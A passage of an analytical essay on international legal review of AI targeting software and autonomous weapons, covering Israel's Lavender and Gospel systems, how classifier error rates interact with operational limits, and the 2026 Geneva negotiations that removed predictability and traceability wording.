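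Buchan applies the definition to three systems that Israel has used in its war with Hamas. According to the press and human rights reports he cites, Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of armed groups, Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Although human analysts check the suggestions and officers decide whether to attack, Buchan considers all three systems means of warfare because they help to identify or locate targets. Article 36 does not bind Israel, but on his view a state party to the Protocol that used similar software would have a duty to review it.

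The United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", so American lawyers must decide whether the software is part of a weapon. Buchan suggests asking whether it is an integral element of one. He regards Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system as a single weapon system because it carries out every step from identifying an incoming rocket to intercepting it. Software that sends a list of names to an analyst is easier to separate from the bomb that someone may drop a week later. A state could therefore review the bomb without reviewing the software that helped to choose its target.

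Goussac and Liivoja recommend a less legalistic approach, in which a state asks whether international law regulates what the software does, whatever category it belongs to. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses reviews of cyber weapons as a guide, since lawyers there already have to decide which programs need review and when changes to them require another. Both approaches seem to suit targeting software better than a rule that depends on whether the software is physically or technically part of a weapon.

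The argument for inspection also applies to advisory software, but the reviewer has to consider the analysts as well, because the software's output doesn't trigger a strike by itself. Suppose a system lists 10,000 people as fighters, 1,000 of them wrongly, and analysts catch 80 per cent of the mistakes. They would still approve 200 people who are not fighters. The reviewer can't estimate this number from the software's error rate alone, or from a rule that a human must approve every name. Testers would have to measure how many mistakes the analysts catch under realistic time pressure.

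When a system lists names for analysts to approve, the definition of a target category needs as much attention as it does in an autonomous weapon. If the developers labelled everyone who worked for an armed group as a fighter, the list might include cooks and clerks whom the law protects as civilians. Analysts who used the same definition would approve their names.

Conditions on use can reduce harm even when a system's recommendations are correct. Buchan points out that Where's Daddy? creates a clear risk to civilians by design because it locates people at home, where their families and neighbours may be. He wants reviews of such systems to require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, and to direct commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition.

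## How predictable is predictable enough?

A reviewer who knows how often a drone's classifier mistakes harmless vehicles for targets, and in which conditions, must still decide whether that is good enough. Because no weapon is perfectly predictable, a rule that autonomous weapons must be "predictable" would ban all of them if states took it literally. Otherwise, each state could decide for itself what the word meant. Diplomats in Geneva therefore debated in September 2026 whether to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" before "predictable".

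### What the qualifiers leave open

The two adverbs mean much the same, and both leave open what the predictability has to be adequate for. On 2 September, Australia said it wanted weapons to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep their functioning and effects within the law, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore also supported a qualifier, because the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the draft required. A qualifier makes clear that the standard is lower than perfection, but leaves the required level undefined.

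Australia's answer suggests a more exact test. A forecast meant to inform a decision is good enough if the decision would be the same across the whole range of outcomes consistent with the evidence. Suppose a commander would accept at most a 2 per cent risk of hitting a civilian vehicle to destroy a particular radar. If the evidence puts the risk between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the weapon is predictable enough for this attack, even though the highest estimate is ten times the lowest. If the range is 0.1 to 20 per cent, it is not, even if the best single estimate is 1 per cent.

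By this test, a weapon could be predictable enough to attack an important radar but not a single lorry, because the commander would accept less risk for the lorry. More trials or a smaller search area could narrow the range of estimates, but the commander also needs some basis for choosing 2 per cent rather than 0.2 or 20.

### Where an acceptable limit could come from

The simplest standard is a fixed error limit, for example that a weapon may mistake no more than one in 1,000 harmless vehicles for targets. Engineers can test this, since about 3,000 independent trials without an error would support it, and every state could apply the same figure. However, the risk under this limit depends on how many harmless vehicles the weapon examines. At that error rate, a drone that examines ten on a desert road has about a 1 per cent chance of mistaking at least one for a target, but the chance rises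 to about 86 per cent if it examines 2,000 in a town. A limit strict enough for the town would rule out many weapons that are safe enough for the desert.

A fixed limit also measures reliability rather than predictability, which depends on whether the user can foresee the errors. Fixed limits are probably most useful as a minimum requirement, to rule out weapons that fail even in their best conditions.

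Testers could also compare the weapon with human soldiers. Self-driving cars have a human baseline because governments count road deaths, but armed forces have no similar count of the harmless vehicles their soldiers wrongly attack or correctly leave alone. Testers could create a baseline by showing soldiers and software the same recorded scenes. The result would depend on which soldiers they chose and how tired those soldiers were. It would also leave out things soldiers can do besides classifying a picture, such as moving closer, asking someone by radio or waiting.

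Even a fair comparison of error rates between soldiers and software can hide a serious fault. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmless vehicles, soldiers would wrongly fire on ten, including one ambulance, and the software would fire on five, all ambulances. The software makes half as many errors but attacks five times as many ambulances. The soldiers' higher error rate doesn't legally excuse this, because the law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in each attack.

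Russia made a similar comparative claim a week after the September session, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that, from the standpoint of humanitarian law, autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm. That may prove true of some weapons, but Russia offered no figures, and testing the claim would require measuring both the weapons and whatever they replace.

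A state can also compare an autonomous weapon with the older weapon it replaces. This has some basis in existing law, which requires attackers to choose available means that keep civilian harm low. If an autonomous drone strike is expected to kill 0.1 civilians and an artillery barrage 0.3, the drone is the better choice for that attack. But a piloted drone might be better than either, so the comparison has to include every available weapon.

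The new weapon may also change how often commanders attack. Ten barrages a month might be expected to kill three civilians. If commanders order forty drone strikes instead, because each one seems acceptable, the strikes might be expected to kill four. Comparing the weapons one attack at a time would favour the drone but would not show this increase.

The fourth option is a limit that varies with the civilians present. Let *N* be the number of harmless objects that the weapon will examine on a mission, *f* its false-positive rate for those objects, and *R* the highest expected number of false matches that the commander may accept. The weapon is acceptable only if

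*f* ≤ *R* / *N*.

If *R* is 0.01, or an average of one false match in 100 missions, a drone that will examine ten harmless vehicles must have a false-positive rate of no more than 0.1 per cent, and one that will examine 10,000 must have a rate of no more than 0.0001 per cent. Testers would need about three million trials without a false positive to support the lower figure. They could not run that many in practice, so nobody could show that the drone was acceptable for that mission.

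This yardstick is the best of the four because it limits the harm itself, and it fits the Australian wording well. But the commander has to estimate *N*, and if there are forty vehicles on the road instead of ten, the risk is four times as high. A careful commander would therefore use high estimates of both *N* and *f*. Someone also has to choose *R*, which should depend on how important the target is. The law still forbids attacks on civilians, so *R* is not a quota of civilians the commander may hit. If the commander learns that a particular match is wrong, the strike is unlawful however low the expected number was.

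### The same gun at sea and in a city

The formula also shows that halving the number of harmless objects reduces the risk as much as halving the classifier's error rate. In an example with invented figures, the software of a ship's missile defence gun wrongly engages one in 1,000 of the harmless aircraft it tracks. At sea, the crew warns other traffic away and switches on the automatic mode for 20 minutes when it expects an attack. Only one activation in ten involves a harmless aircraft. The armed forces then put the same gun and software on a roof in a city, where 600 harmless aircraft, helicopters and drones pass within range each day, spread evenly over 24 hours.

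| Use of the gun | Harmless aircraft tracked | Expected mistaken engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea, 20 minutes | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| City, 24 hours | 600 | 0.6 |
| City, 20 minutes | 8.3 | 0.0083 |
| City, 20 minutes, in a sector with a tenth of the traffic | 0.83 | 0.00083 |

At sea, the crew can expect one mistaken engagement in 10,000 activations. In the city, a gun that runs all day would make more than one mistake every two days on average. To match the rate at sea by improving the software alone, engineers would have to reduce its errors to one in six million aircraft, which would take about 18 million trials without an error to demonstrate. Limits on time and area cut the expected number of mistakes in the city by a factor of 720, to about eight times the number at sea, without any change to the software.

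Another advantage of such limits over a better classifier is that they still work if the test results turn out to be wrong. Suppose unfamiliar weather makes the software perform 100 times worse than in its tests. The expected number of mistakes would rise to 0.01 per activation at sea, which is still low, and to 60 a day in the city. Even if the software fired at everything it tracked, it would hit an average of only 0.1 harmless aircraft per activation at sea. Operational limits can therefore make a weapon's effects predictable even when nobody can predict how its classifier will perform.

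A cap on the number of engagements has a similar effect. If the gun must stop after two engagements until a person reactivates it, it can't make more than two mistakes in a row, whatever is wrong with the software.

Limits on the type of target are harder to assess. Any limit reduces risk only if it excludes objects that the weapon would otherwise have attacked. If the gun may fire only at objects faster than 300 metres a second, airliners near an airport are safe from it. But if the software's few mistakes all involve fighter jets, protecting the airliners removes none of those mistakes. The same applies to the sector in the table, whose figures assume that the software is no more likely to misidentify aircraft there than elsewhere.

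These limits also make the gun less useful militarily. A gun that ignores slow objects won't stop slow attack drones, and a gun that is active for only 20 minutes is useful only if someone can predict the attack. Some dangers remain whatever the limits. Even when the gun correctly destroys a missile, the wreckage falls on streets and homes if this happens over a city rather than the sea.

### How four words left the Geneva text

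An earlier version of the rolling text, the draft that states negotiated in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), called for effects that were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The version of 18 December 2025 instead called for effects that the people responsible for the weapon's use could have "adequately anticipated and controlled". It listed ways to achieve this, including limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

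The December wording was better in one respect, because it specified whose forecast mattered and what those people had to do about it. It also banned the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. But an armed force could meet this standard without recording why a weapon struck what it did, so the new wording could not replace traceability.

The four terms came back in the summer. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new text on 5 June 2026 and included it in the draft final report of 7 July, according to a United Nations transcript of the session's opening meeting. The ICRC considered the restored paragraph essential. In its view, the paragraph and the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects together put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The changes are hard to follow because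 the paragraph numbers differ from draft to draft.

| Text | Paragraph | Wording on predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rolling text | – | Effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" |
| 18 December 2025 | III.7(B) | Effects "adequately anticipated and controlled" |
| 7 July 2026 | 39(c) | The four terms restored |
| Chair's suggestions, 11 August | 40(c) | The four terms, without "adequately" or "sufficiently" |
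| 3 September | 39 | The terms kept, with an explanation of their meaning |
| Final report, 4 September | – | The four terms removed |

On 2 September, states debated the Chair's August suggestions. France, Japan and Britain joined Australia and Singapore in asking for a qualifier. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user or commander would want a weapon to have both. Peru, Spain, Panama and Mexico also wanted to keep the paragraph's main concepts.

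Britain objected to "traceable", pointing out that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It added that engineers use "traceable" to mean that a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, not that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable person. Britain thought this so close to explainability that the text should refer only to explainability. The definition is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a strike can be traceable even when nobody can explain the classifier's output. If the text required only explainability, a state could give a plausible reason for each output and keep no records.

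States also disagreed about how realistic tests should be. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and mentioned the systems' limitations and possible bias in their algorithms. Australia, too, asked the Chair to restore the word "realistic". Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might establish a weapon's performance. Observers from Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed the wording "representative and anticipated operational environments", with simulation as one possible method.

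The observers' wording is the best of these because it calls for representative tests, which have to resemble the conditions the weapon will meet. A simulator can look realistic and still contain the wrong mix of vehicles. But even representative tests leave out conditions nobody anticipated, including most new enemy tricks, so they don't resolve Mexico's concern.

The next morning the Chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the four terms as agreed terms of humanitarian law or interpret them in the same way. He said he had added an explanation in the hope of a compromise. South Korea, France and Canada could accept the whole draft. Switzerland and Brazil warned against further deletions.

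The United States praised the draft's overall approach but wanted it to state legal principles accurately and to make clear which provisions were not legal principles. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction but said that several points needed more work and that it had not yet had time to study the new language. Neither country mentioned the four terms in these first reactions, but the American position suggests a likely objection, since no treaty on the law of war lists "predictable" or "explainable" as a separate requirement.

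The Chair stopped the clock on the evening of Friday 4 September so that talks could continue, and states adopted the final report early the next morning. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reported that the adopted text contained no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and blamed changes demanded by states including Russia and the United States. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026) relays a report from anonymous sources that diplomats from the two countries deleted the words "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours. Austria publicly complained of fundamental last-minute changes by "a few delegations", which it did not name. The removal is well established, but the evidence of who demanded it is weaker.

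### What remained after the deletion

When the Chair presented the final report to states a week later, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood". The December text had asked states to ensure that the weapons' capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood". The Chair had explained on 3 September that the draft required only that people could understand something because it is difficult to ensure that they actually do. Under this wording, a drone's effects can be understood if a manual accurately describes its weaknesses, even if its commander has never read the manual and doesn't understand those effects.

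How much else states lost depends on the remaining paragraphs. Before the deletion, the observers from Utrecht had argued that the text would keep most of the substance of the four terms without the disputed paragraph. A ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate amounts to requiring predictability. Provisions on testing and biased data concern reliability, and provisions on understanding a weapon's capabilities and limits overlap with explainability.

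Traceability had the least support elsewhere in the text, so the observers suggested adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations. It would have asked states to keep records, such as operational logs, so that they could review how a weapon had functioned. The next day, the Chair instead shortened that paragraph to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. The deletion therefore probably did the most damage to traceability, which investigators need after a mistaken strike.

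In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the adoption that it was joining the consensus on the understanding that the final report created no new legal obligations and did not require anyone to share source code or training data. Other states may read the report differently, but Türkiye's interpretation shows how little the report would help a buyer whose supplier refuses to disclose how a weapon categorises targets.

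### Would a ban on unpredictable weapons add anything?

The ICRC has argued since 2021 that states should expressly ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The word "sufficiently" raises the same difficulty here as in the GGE's drafts. The proposal covers weapons that are unpredictable because of either their design or how they are used. A classifier acceptable over open water could therefore come under the ban if a commander used it over a town where nobody had tested it.

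States that oppose new rules reply that existing law covers unpredictable weapons. They argue that it is already unlawful to use a weapon so unpredictable that commanders can't judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive. In their view, a new ban would either repeat the law or prohibit weapons that commanders can use lawfully. Russia, which takes this position, sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wants each state to decide how humans should control its weapons.

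This argument is fairly strong against the ban on unpredictable weapons, partly because the ICRC compares using such weapons to firing blindly, which the law already forbids. The observers from Utrecht similarly said that existing rules presuppose predictability. They agreed with the critics that terms such as "reliability" lack settled meanings, so they wanted the text to spell out the requirements behind these terms in several places.

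Existing law is less helpful for deciding whether a particular weapon is predictable enough. It sets no error limit, doesn't specify how closely tests must resemble the conditions of use, and requires no log of what the weapon detected. Two states could therefore agree that unpredictable weapons are illegal and still reach opposite conclusions about the same drone. Ukraine pointed out that some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective weapon reviews while some parties to it have none, so a state's formal obligations are a poor guide to what it checks. A new instrument could help even if it only defined the evidence that states need.

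Two of the ICRC's other proposals would clearly go beyond existing law. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profiles represent people. It also asked them to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The December text had restricted use to "military objects", but the July draft did not. The ICRC thought the text was significantly weaker without the two rules.

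It gave three main reasons for the ban on targeting people. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It expected police and other security forces to start using them. It also feared that armed groups, criminals and terrorists would acquire them. The proposed wording would still allow an attack on a crewed tank, provided the weapon's target profile described the tank and not the people.

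These rules would work like the limits on the ship's gun. They would exclude the targets whose legal status is hardest to establish with sensors, so states would have less need to agree on how accurate a classifier must be. They would also be easier to check than a requirement that a weapon be "adequately predictable", since a reviewer can read a list of target classes in minutes.

These rules would also ban some attacks that are lawful today. An enemy could move its missiles in civilian lorries, for instance, knowing that autonomous weapons may not target lorries. The attacker could still use a weapon with a human operator, but that might be slow or impossible under jamming. Whether the protection justifies giving up these attacks depends partly on how often civilian lorries would otherwise be hit by mistake, and nobody has published reliable figures on this.

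### The Review Conference of November 2026

The final report left the convention's Review Conference to endorse the GGE's work and decide what should come next. Human Rights Watch reported that by early September 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. According to the legal news service Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states during the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Because the second count used a looser criterion, the difference doesn't show that 22 more states had come to support negotiations. The majority could not force a decision, because the convention works by consensus.

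The conference ran from Monday 16 November to Saturday 21 November and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate".

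States instead gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will decide after the drafting is finished whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a negotiating mandate would not settle the remaining disputes.

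The new mandate allows states to restore the four terms or replace them with more exact requirements, such as keeping logs or testing weapons in representative conditions. States could agree on these before they settle the instrument's legal force. But any party can block agreement, and in the meantime each state decides for itself what counts as adequate, as the United States does with the "sufficient confidence" in a weapon that its directive calls for.
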